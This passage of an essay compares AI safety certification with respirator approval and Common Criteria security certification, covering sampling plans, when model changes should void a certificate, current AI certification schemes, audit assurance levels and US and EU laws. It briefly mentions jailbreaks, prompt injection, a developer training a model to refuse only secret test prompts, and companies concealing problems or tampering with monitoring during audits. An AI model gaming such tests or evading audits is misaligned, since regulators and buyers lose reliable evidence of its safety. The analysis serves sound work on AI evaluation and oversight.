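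In November 2026 NIOSH published advice on testing such stocks, which Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026) summarizes. NIOSH advises managers without a sampling expert to take 40 respirators at random from each production lot. A laboratory then runs three pass/fail tests at an airflow of 85 liters a minute. Resistance to breathing out must be below 25 millimeters of water, and resistance to breathing in below 35. The filter must let through no more than 5 percent of the particles, and this test has to come last because it uses salt.

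If all 40 respirators pass, the manager can be 95 percent confident that at most about 7 percent of the lot is defective, since 0.93 to the power of 40 is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 respirators, and the tests use them up.

Lot quality assurance sampling, the technique that NIOSH recommends, can pass a lot even if some of the sampled items fail. Yorio, Rottach and Dubaniewicz, in *Quality Assurance Sampling Plans in US Stockpiles for Personal Protective Equipment* (2019), explain that managers first choose the highest defect rate they will tolerate. They reject a lot only if its sample has so many failures that a lot with exactly that defect rate would produce at least as many less than about 5 percent of the time. With a sample of 32 and a tolerated rate of 15 percent, they would reject the lot if nine or more items failed.

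For a sample of 40 and a tolerated rate of 5 percent, the same method gives a cutoff of five failures. A lot with four failures would stay in the stockpile, even though its true defect rate could be as high as 21 percent. A lot with a defect rate of 15 percent, three times the tolerated rate, would pass the test about a quarter of the time.

This rule helps the manager avoid throwing away good respirators, which makes sense when replacements may be scarce. A certifier should care more about avoiding passing defective ones, because other people will rely on whatever it passes.

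In a companion paper with the same main title, Dubaniewicz, Rottach and Yorio (2019) also simulated how often to test. They assumed that 1 percent of a lot went bad each year and tested 32 units at a time for five years. Yearly testing missed the decline in 6 of 150 runs, while testing every three years missed it in 61. But frequent testing had no advantage when the total number of units tested was the same. They expected it to be more useful for detecting sudden changes. AI models usually change suddenly, when the developer releases an update, so they should be retested after such events as well as at regular intervals.

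### Which changes should end an AI certificate

Heron's certificate ends on May 31, 2027, or as soon as Larkfield changes the release, the filter or the account checks. This leaves out new tools and new attacks, among other things. A better rule would depend on what has happened to the evidence:

- *Void:* the product is no longer the one Calder tested.
- *Suspend:* the product is the same, but there is a specific reason to doubt the result.
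- *Retest:* the change is of a kind that the original test allowed for, so the certificate stays valid if a quick check finds no problem.

| Change | Effect on the certificate | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larkfield updates the model's weights | Void for the new version | Nobody can reliably predict from the new weights how refusals will change |
| A customer fine-tunes Heron (trains it further on the customer's own data) | Void for that customer's version | Even harmless data can weaken refusals |
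| Larkfield removes or replaces the filter | Void | The filter is part of the tested product |
| The filter breaks down for an hour | Suspended for that hour | The service can detect this and hide the mark |
| Larkfield adds a tool, such as web search | Void for the service with the tool | Calder's teams didn't have it |
| Larkfield rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that Heron gets before each conversation | Retest before release if Calder tried a range of prompts, otherwise void | The range gives some evidence about similar prompts |
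| Someone finds a new attack that works | Suspended | The result may no longer hold |

When a certificate is void, Calder could decide how much of the test to repeat, as NIOSH does when a manufacturer modifies a respirator. But a NIOSH engineer can often see that a new strap color won't affect the filter, and nobody can tell what a weight update will affect just by inspecting it.

### The rule in two invented cases

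In February 2027 Larkfield retrains Heron slightly to make it better with spreadsheets. The rule voids the certificate for the new version, and Calder repeats the first part of its test with 600 new harmful requests. As before, Heron passes if it gives at most two harmful answers.

If the update has raised the rate of harmful answers from one in 300 to one in 100, Heron has a 94 percent chance of failing. But it will also fail about a third of the time if the rate is still one in 300, and Larkfield would understandably ask for another try. If Calder allowed three tries, the worse model's chance of passing would rise from 6 to 17 percent. It would be better to send 3,000 requests and allow up to 18 harmful answers, which reduces both kinds of error to about 1 percent.

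Calder also has to decide whether to bring back its 20 teams. If it doesn't, the new certificate should give only the result for single requests and list persistent attackers under "not evaluated".

In the other case, Larkfield changes nothing, but in March a researcher calls Calder's duty desk to report a new kind of request that gets harmful answers from Heron 3.1. Under the new rule, Calder reproduces the attack and suspends the certificate the same day, whereas the original wording would have kept it valid until the end of May.

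By the next morning, Larkfield has a filter that stops the attack. Installing it would void the certificate, so the company has a reason to keep the weaker filter and argue with Calder instead. The rule needs an exception for urgent repairs. Larkfield should be able to install the new filter immediately while the certificate stays suspended. Calder can lift the suspension once the filter passes a retest that includes the new attack.

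### When models change faster than the tests

NIOSH can approve respirators slowly because a model may stay the same for years. AI models can change more often. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in 2026, and developers can also change a model between numbered versions. Each of Calder's teams needs five working weeks to complete its 200 hours, so if Larkfield updated Heron every month, it would never be selling the version the teams had most recently tested.

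Automated retesting answers part of this objection. A computer can send 3,000 requests overnight, so Calder could check every update before release. Calder would have to keep the requests secret and replace them regularly, or Larkfield could train Heron to refuse those and little else. A larger problem is that a determined group would adapt its requests to Heron's answers, which a fixed list can't do. AI systems that play the attacker could adapt, but Calder would first need to compare their results with those of human teams on the same model. Even then, the comparison might not hold for the next model, just as the formula for converting latex scores to salt scores may fail for a new filter material.

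A short expiry limits how long an outdated certificate can mislead people. It also helps with gradual changes that no single event reveals, such as attackers becoming more skilled. But if Calder repeated the full test every three months, the teams' budgets alone would total $1.2 million a year. Three months is also far too long to wait once a working attack is public, so Calder would still need the power to suspend certificates.

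Even if Larkfield changes the filter less often than the model, a change to the model could invalidate a certificate that covers only the filter, because whether the filter recognizes a dangerous answer depends partly on how the model words it. NIOSH does not approve respirator parts on their own, and that rule makes sense here too.

If a certificate covers accidents, customers can keep using the older version that was certified. The pharmacy can count tablets with the same model for a year if the developer keeps it available, and it loses little by missing the updates. This doesn't work for misuse, because an attacker will choose whichever version is easiest to exploit. Certifying last month's Heron doesn't prevent misuse if this month's version is also on sale and has weaker refusals. Larkfield would have to hold back each update until Calder had tested it, much as a respirator maker has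 to wait for NIOSH before selling a modified model as approved.

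## Judging the AI certificates, audits and laws that exist now

Calder is invented, but companies can already buy certificates for AI systems, and lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to require reports, tests and audits. A buyer can judge any of these by asking which threat it covers, which version of the system it covers, which test the system had to pass, what is excluded, and who checks afterward.

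The answers differ widely among five schemes. HITRUST, a US organization that certifies information security, offers a certificate for the security of AI systems. UL Solutions, the company behind the UL mark on electrical goods, offers an AI safety certificate under the conditions in its *Service Terms* (2026). ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its work on AI, and auditors certify organizations against it. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots by how often they give hazardous answers. EuroSafeAI, a research group based in Zurich, certifies individual models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in its *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026).

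| Scheme | Threat | Version | Test | Exclusions | Checks afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HITRUST | 13 security threats to AI systems | The provider's deployed system and the IT around it | Up to 44 security requirements | Ethics, privacy, harm to people, employees' use of AI | Expires after one or two years |
| UL Solutions | None named in the terms | The product as described in the company's files | Requirements that the company selects or writes | Larger products that contain the certified one | Yearly surveillance; expires after three years |
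| ISO/IEC 42001 | None; the organization assesses its own risks | No model, only a management system | An audit of policies, records and practice | Whatever the organization leaves out of its scope | Usually yearly audits and renewal after three years |
| AILuminate | 12 categories of hazardous answers | The model that MLCommons tested | About 12,000 unpublished prompts | Attacks spread over several messages, among others | A new version needs a new test |
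| EuroSafeAI | Four kinds of political and human rights harm | A model name | No settings or pass mark on the certificate | None listed | No expiry date |

### Threats

HITRUST names its threats most precisely. Its list includes prompt injection and older kinds of attack that AI makes worse. According to a page in its draft manual, the certification doesn't assess ethics, privacy or "AI safety", by which HITRUST means making sure that a system doesn't harm people. A hospital could therefore buy a certified chatbot that resists every outside attacker but gives patients dangerous advice, and the certificate would still be correct. These exclusions are as useful as the cautions on an N95's label, but only if the buyer knows about the page.

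AILuminate instead covers hazards that a model poses to its user or the public. Its categories include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. A good grade is therefore little evidence that a model resists prompt injection, and a HITRUST certificate is little evidence that a chatbot will refuse to help with a crime.

EuroSafeAI scores a model on human rights, sociopolitical harms such as propaganda and surveillance, the distortion of history, and support for authoritarian rule. All of these matter, but the title "AI Safety" suggests a broader scope, and none of the four scores covers weapons, cyberattacks or accidents. NIOSH bans names like "Flu Respirator" and would presumably object to this title too.

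UL Solutions' terms do not name a threat. They commit the company to determining whether a product meets requirements "identified solely by UL", and allow it to write new criteria where none exist. The customer also gets a report that documents those criteria and may well name the threat. A buyer who sees only the certificate should ask for the report.

The terms do exclude any separate product that incorporates the certified one, so a robot that uses certified speech software remains uncertified. They also forbid the customer to advertise that the company is "endorsing or certifying the Product", even though the customer has paid for a certificate of compliance. The clause is probably meant to prevent exaggeration, but it leaves the customer unsure what it may truthfully print.

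### Tests

Of the five schemes, AILuminate is the most like a laboratory test. MLCommons sends a model about 12,000 prompts that it doesn't publish, so developers can't train on them, and other AI models judge the answers. MLCommons then grades the model mainly by comparing it with a reference based on smaller, openly available models. A model is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many hazardous answers as the reference. It is "Very Good" if it gives fewer than that, "Fair" if it gives more, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many as the reference. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, which is that no more than 0.1 percent of answers are hazardous.

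If the reference gives hazardous answers to 2 percent of prompts, a model that does so for 3 percent would still be graded "Good", with about 360 hazardous answers in 12,000. If MLCommons switched to a reference at 1 percent, the same model would be on the border between "Fair" and "Poor" without having changed. The pass mark for an N95 stays the same when other filters improve. A relative grade helps someone choose between models, but it can't establish that any of them is safe enough.

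AILuminate tests models with single requests, while a determined attacker rewords a request until it works. MLCommons acknowledges this limit and published a first version of a separate jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. That is a reasonable response as long as nobody presents the original grade as a measure of resistance to attack.

HITRUST checks whether a provider meets its requirements instead of measuring how a model responds to a fixed set of attacks. It tailors the requirements to the system, so two certified providers may have met different numbers of the 44 requirements. Meeting a requirement to defend against prompt injection is evidence that a provider has a defense, but it doesn't give the share of attacks that get through, which a buyer would need for a calculation like the ones for leaking masks.

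ISO/IEC 42001 certification is further removed from the product. Auditors check whether an organization has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assessed those risks, and reviewed and corrected its own practices. Two certified companies can therefore sell models that differ greatly in how easily criminals can get help from them. The certificates may still be useful, because good management plausibly outlasts any one model and improves all of them. NIOSH reviews a respirator maker's quality control for much the same reason, but it also tests the respirator. HITRUST recommends its own certification as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001, which seems the right way to see both.

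### What a score of 78 hides

Llama 4 Maverick's certificate shows "78 / 100" in large type and a grade of B, or "Good". The number is the plain average of the model's four scores. Readers can compare the model with OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex in the index of 14 models in EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026).

| Score | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human rights | 67.6 | 76.4 |
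| Resistance to sociopolitical harm | 89 | 100 |
| Resistance to historical revisionism | 92.15 | 1.94 |
| Resistance to authoritarianism | 63 | 78 |
| Composite | 78 (B) | 64 (C) |

Llama's scores range from 63, a C on the certificate's own scale, to 92.15, an A. A newspaper that wanted help with history and a group that monitored dictatorships would have good reason to weigh these scores differently, but the composite is the same for both. GPT-5-Codex beats Llama on three of the four scores, yet its composite is 14 points lower. NIOSH doesn't average this way. A respirator whose filter stops only 80 percent of the salt fails as an N95, however easy it is to breathe through.

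The composite can also hide a measurement error. On historical revisionism, eight of the 14 models score below 2.3, and the other six score between 47 and 97. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a close relative of GPT-5-Codex, scores 79.1. A gap this wide seems more likely to come from a fault in the data or the scoring than from a real difference between such similar models. Without the historical revisionism scores, GPT-5-Codex would average 84.8 and Llama 73.2, which reverses their order.

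The grade on EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) for DeepSeek V4 Flash is certainly wrong. The certificate grades the model D, or "Poor", which requires a composite below 50, but it lists the composite as "NaN / 100" ("not a number") because the score for historical revisionism is missing. The other three scores add up to 212, so the composite, which is the average of all four, would be 53 even if the missing score were zero.

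EuroSafeAI labels all its data preliminary, promises revisions and lists peer-reviewed papers on its methods. This is a fair answer to complaints about individual numbers, but a weaker defense of putting those numbers on a document titled "certificate", with a grade and an identification number.

Another benchmark shows how much a model's safety score depends on which threats are tested. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick averages 0.71 out of 1, not far from EuroSafeAI's 78 percent, but it gets only 0.55 for system and operational risks, which EuroSafeAI's four scores largely leave out. The institute also specifies the exact variant of the model, including the number format of its weights, while EuroSafeAI gives only the name. The name doesn't identify a specific version, since anyone can download Llama and run a modified copy.

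### After the certificate

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. By that standard, the three-year term of UL Solutions' certificate looks far too long.

UL Solutions' terms partly address product changes by requiring the customer to report every one, and UL Solutions then decides whether the change needs a new assessment. If the customer doesn't report a change, the certificate is no longer valid. The customer must also report any sign that the product could create a substantial hazard, and UL Solutions may inspect sites unannounced. These formal powers are strong and resemble NIOSH's. But a developer that updates its model every month would have to send about 36 notices over three years, and between the yearly checks UL Solutions depends largely on the developer to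 send them.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how far an audit can be trusted. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What an auditor could conclude | What could still go unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several variants of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a stated danger | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any concealment |
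| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Sampled logs, full safety cases, staff interviews; all safeguards removable | The company's tests are repeatable, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and decisions | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion |
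| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The level measures confidence, not safety, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer used to respirators, where a P100 filters better than an N95, could easily assume that a higher number means a safer product.

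SecureBio had three weeks of access to GPT-6.2 Astra, including variants without the external filters. This arrangement looks much like an AAL-1 engagement limited to one hazard. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

They want auditors to assess whole companies because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They describe four ways this happens, which are easy to picture at Larkfield:

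- Auditors examine the public version of Heron, while a business partner uses a preview with weaker safeguards.
- Larkfield adds a tool or relaxes a filter after the audit, so the audited system is no longer the one on sale.
- Heron refuses a harmful task in one conversation, but a user splits the task into harmless-looking pieces.
- The public service is secure, but a thief can copy the weights from a research server.

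This argument is convincing when the concern is weapons misuse, where an attacker can pick the weakest point in the company. It is less convincing for the pharmacy, which needs to know how often one version miscounts tablets and would learn little from an audit of the developer's management. Brundage and colleagues allow narrower audits but want auditors to state what they assumed about everything else.

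Their proposal would answer four of the five questions. A report would name the risks covered and give reasons for any exclusions, including any refusal of access. A certification would state the model version, safety settings and route of access, and would lapse or drop to a lower status after a material change. The proposal doesn't specify which test a company would have to pass, since they concede that no detailed, generally accepted criteria exist for such audits. Several of them also work for organizations that assess AI systems, including METR and UL Solutions, and so might benefit from more demand for audits. The paper lists everyone's affiliation and states that authorship implies no endorsement by an employer.

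### What the laws require

None of the laws below creates an equivalent of NIOSH approval for general-purpose models.

| Law or framework | Named threat | Test conditions | Stated limits | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Three kinds of catastrophe | The developer's choice | Intended uses and general restrictions | Incident reports to the state |
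| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same three | The developer's choice | The same | Incident reports and registration |
| Illinois's SB 315, in stages from January 1, 2027 | The same three | The developer's choice | The same | Also a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| US voluntary framework | Hacking | Classified | Not public | The government runs the tests |
| EU conformity assessment | Risks to health, safety and rights in listed uses | General requirements, with standards to fill in the detail | Intended purpose, tested accuracy, known risks | For some systems only |

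The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines its threat fairly precisely. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in similar form, and it is far too narrow to cover a pharmacy's miscounts.

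The law requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, assess their models and use outside evaluators, but it does not prescribe any test. For each new or substantially modified model, they must summarize the results of their assessments. Every developer of such a model, regardless of revenue, must also list the model's intended uses, general restrictions and supported languages. The developer does not have to state which of those languages it tested the safeguards in, or which attackers it left out of the tests.

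One provision prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. A developer could therefore break the law by falsely claiming in a system card that its model can't do an expert's work on new weapons.

An analysis prepared for the California Legislature called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The law's findings defend this approach on the grounds that rules should weigh benefits against risks and avoid burdening smaller companies, and that further legislation may follow.

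New York's law, as amended by the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. It requires a framework described "in detail" and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Lawmakers weakened other parts before finalizing the law. The final version omits the outside audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The lower fine is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face it.

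### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the first state to require audits. From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, but the auditor doesn't have to test a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which is broader than what the text requires.

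The audit could still matter, because that section obliges developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company promised to keep successful jailbreaks below 1 percent, an auditor could check whether it had done so. But the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded contained no such threshold. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards gives an auditor little to check, so companies may benefit from being vague under this law unless regulators or customers demand numerical limits.

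The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The report must describe material deviations, the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack AI safety expertise and AI researchers often lack audit experience (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

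The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think rules like this are necessary but not enough, because an auditor may still want to be hired again next year. NIOSH also charges the respirator makers it assesses, but a maker who dislikes its standards can't apply to a competing certifier instead.

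### Secret federal tests

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up the federal framework. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to fall under the framework (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). The NSA also runs the classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The order disclaims any mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

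Hacking is the named threat in the White House's voluntary AI safety tests. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that when the administration finished the details in August, an official wouldn't say which metrics it would use or how it would report results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

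The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The White House has said it isn't conducting any oversight of AI models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation (King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

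There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but those reasons don't apply to the kind of attacker the tests represent, the safeguards that were on, or the result that would cause concern. Without these details, a customer could learn very little from a developer's statement that its model "went through federal testing."

### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act comes closest to product certification, but it mainly covers specific uses. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, a provider must establish that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. For most of the listed uses, the provider makes this assessment itself. An outside body must take part in assessing some biometric systems, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already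 need outside approval.

The Act requires something closer to a label than the US laws do. The provider's instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy, and known circumstances that could create risks. A substantial modification generally requires a new assessment.

Much of the technical detail for the EU AI Act is meant to come from European standards, which the standards bodies have been late to deliver. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create the same presumption. HITRUST says its own certification covers most of the Act's security duties to some degree, but not the duties on fundamental rights, safety and ethics.

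The Act originally set a start date of August 2, 2026 for the rules on most high-risk uses, and August 2, 2027 for those on AI in regulated products. Because of the delay, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The Act as amended gives the current dates.

Larkfield wouldn't need a conformity assessment or a certificate from anyone before selling a general-purpose model like Heron. But since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce serious risks. Larkfield would therefore have to test whether Heron helps people make weapons.

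## Should a certificate cover only the threats that were tested?

Calder's certificate for Heron covers untrained groups working with a known pathogen. It lists trained biologists, new pathogens and all but three languages as "not evaluated". Whether Calder was right to limit the certificate this way depends on what a certifier may reasonably vouch for, and there are at least four answers to that question.

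### Four answers

The narrowest approach is listing, which NIOSH uses for gases. A certificate covers only the threats that the certifier tested by name. HITRUST comes close to this for AI. Listing is appealing because a reader can trace every line of the certificate back to a test. If a line is wrong, someone can repeat the test to find out why. The certifier also never has to guess about attacks it hasn't seen.

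A bolder option is to certify against a whole class of threats, based on one hard test and an argument for extending the result to the rest of the class. NIOSH takes this approach, called bounding, to particles. Bounding is most valuable against new threats, because a list of tested threats goes out of date and an attacker can read it and choose a threat that isn't on it. No existing AI scheme seems to work this way. The closest thing is Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for image classifiers.

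Others would certify only a whole deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer safety questions about a model without knowing the context of its use. Computer security has an older version of this view. In 1970, a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware distinguished "design certification" of a product from "installation certification", which also covers the equipment in place and the procedures of the organization that runs it. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, point out that the main schemes for security products certify only designs.

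The most skeptical answer is to certify nothing until someone has shown that test results predict harm. The Centre for Future Generations seems close to this view, at least in the title of *We have no Science of safe AI*. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly ask a related question about IT security, whether the leading standard can give people justified confidence in a product. The worry is that a buyer will drop other precautions because of an irrelevant test, and end up less safe than with no certificate.

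But proof can take a very long time. CDC recommended respirators for tuberculosis wards before anyone had measured how many infections they prevent, and the later influenza trials were still inconclusive. A certifier who had insisted on such evidence might never have approved the N95. For biological weapons, the evidence would have to include attacks. Requiring such evidence is much more reasonable for common, minor harms. A pharmacy that counts tablets in 300 photographs a day makes about 9,000 counts a month. If the certificate implies a 1 percent error rate, the pharmacy should find about 90 errors, and if it finds 300, something is wrong with the test.

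Certifying only deployments seems sound in principle, but a certifier would have to retest the same model for every customer. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or context around it. A model's certificate can still be part of the evidence in a safety case for the whole deployment.

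So the practical choice for a model certificate is mostly between listing and bounding. The software industry has decades of experience with listing.

### How the Common Criteria work

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. The United States and its allies created them in the 1990s to replace their separate national schemes. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), dates from May 2026.

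A *protection profile* describes what buyers need from a type of product, such as an operating system or a smartcard, without referring to any one maker's design. A *security target* sets out what a particular product protects, against which threats, under which assumptions and by what means. The *evaluated configuration* is the exact version and settings that the laboratory examined. The settings matter because an operating system might meet its security target with remote access switched off but fail with it on.

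The Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) defines a threat as someone or something taking a harmful action against something valuable. A profile can describe an attacker by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation, much as an AI threat model does. Evaluators don't test the assumptions, so if the security target assumes that administrators are honest, the buyer has to make sure that they are. The standard also warns against presenting an evaluation of one part of a product as an evaluation of the whole.

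Laboratories check products at one of seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Like the AI Assurance Levels for audits, these measure how thoroughly a product was checked, not how secure it is. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a buyer who needs software that paints the screen black, when a vendor could get an EAL4 rating for software that very reliably paints it red.

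### Windows 2000 and the friendly network

In October 2002, Microsoft (2002) announced that Windows 2000 had earned a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 for the "broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system. The effort had taken several years and millions of dollars. The evaluation covered three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one further patch.

Microsoft had chosen the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The NSA wrote it for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The profile states that it is not intended to protect against determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. It also assumes that every computer connected to the system is under the same management and follows the same security rules, which is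 not true of the internet. The profile lists no explicit threats, because the NSA derived its requirements from an organization's security policies.

"Non-hostile" is a slightly unfair summary of what the certificate covered. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the US body that oversaw the evaluation, notes that users might try to get around the controls, though administrators were assumed to be trustworthy. The certificate was therefore relevant to the threat from a nosy employee, but it was of little use to anyone worried about strangers on the internet, who by 2002 were a threat to almost every Windows user.

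Shapiro, a researcher in operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, advised users, given the profile's limits, not to connect the computer to the internet, run email, or install software unless they completely trusted its developer. Shapiro concluded that Microsoft had spent millions to show that Windows 2000 met "an inadequate set of requirements", and that buyers could be fairly confident that it met them. Shapiro added that this was the most complete operating system profile then available and that commercial systems based on Unix were no better.

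In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Shapiro (2002) also objected to the profile describing its setting as "moderate" risk. He thought readers should read this as "low", because the term had come into use when computers weren't routinely on the internet.

Shapiro's complaint about the evaluation itself is weaker. He wrote that an EAL4 evaluation doesn't have to examine the software at all. According to NIAP, the evaluators installed five configurations, ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each, and wrote further tests for areas they thought it had missed. Shapiro still had a point, because testing that security features work is quite different from searching the code for flaws. A blogger replied in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004) that people often overstate what a Common Criteria certificate means for security.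 That seems right, and it is close to Shapiro's own complaint, since the certificate was accurate about a situation that few buyers were in.

### Threats that belong to nobody

If a certifier excludes a threat, there may be no one else to deal with it. *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, gives the example of electronic signatures in Europe. A certified smartcard can sign a document securely, but a virus on the owner's computer can swap the document before it reaches the card. The people who wrote the requirements found this problem too hard and left it out. The card therefore puts a "secure" signature on whatever the virus sends it, and EU law requires businesses to recognize such signatures.

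Murdoch and colleagues describe a similar gap in the IBM 4758, which banks used to store cryptographic keys. Its hardware, which included a tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors, had passed the highest level of a US government standard. The evaluation didn't cover the banking software that controlled how keys could leave the device. In 2001, researchers found that an attacker could extract the keys using the software's commands and about two days of computing, without triggering any of the sensors.

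One remedy is a mandatory minimum list of threats. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A certifier could require a line for each, giving either a result or the reason there is none. This would stop people from forgetting a threat on the list, but a line reading "trained biologists: not evaluated" would not make anyone responsible for that threat.

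Respirator approvals can be narrow because OSHA makes the employer responsible for what they don't cover. A law could likewise make Larkfield responsible for every listed threat that no certificate covers. The certificate could then name the responsible party beside each exclusion.

This answers much, but not all, of the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy" and think nobody yet has a good understanding of how to allocate liability. A list of tested threats also goes out of date. According to Anderson, a laboratory in 2000 might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes but not mentioned "bumping", another way to open locks. By 2010, better tools had made bumping a major threat. Insurance laboratories in some countries, such as Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, but US laboratories seem reluctant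 to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

### Who chooses the threats

A developer who can choose which threats are tested has a reason to choose easy ones. The Common Criteria offer only limited protection against this. The standard treats the definition of the security problem as "axiomatic", so the evaluation doesn't cover how that definition was reached, although evaluators may notice unrealistic assumptions. Anderson reports that vendors write profiles around what they can do easily. For example, a vendor might have a laboratory evaluate a device's startup code but not most of its operating system. One profile for cash dispensers "elected not to include any security policy".

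A list of threats can be outdated even when someone other than the vendor writes it. The NSA, which had no commercial stake in Windows, wrote the profile used to certify Windows 2000, but it carried over the requirements from a 1985 Defense Department standard.

Committees have had mixed results too. Since 2015, companies, governments and academics have developed joint profiles for whole classes of product. Anderson judges that vendors have captured this process outside Europe. Japanese companies, for example, sell certified fax machines that don't encrypt anything and just work as ordinary fax machines. Companies can also lobby for requirements that are too strict. Smartcard makers pushed laboratories to make developers of cryptographic products work on systems cut off from the internet, which seriously burdens rivals who rely on cloud services.

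A minimum list for AI should therefore specify each threat's difficulty as well as its topic. "Biological misuse" could mean one question or 200 hours of effort by a team that knows how the filter works. Developers should be free to add threats but not to remove any. The Common Criteria already allow add-on modules, such as one for Bluetooth that extends a profile for mobile devices. Presenters at ICCC, a Common Criteria conference, have proposed a modular profile for machine-learning systems. An AI list could similarly have a core for every general-purpose model and a module for models that browse the web.

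The list also needs a review date. The profile for Windows 2000 stayed valid until December 2009, according to sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*. With these rules, a mandatory list should work fairly well against one self-interested developer, but it will work less well if all the large developers want the same easy list and sit on the committee.

### Narrow certificates, broad readings

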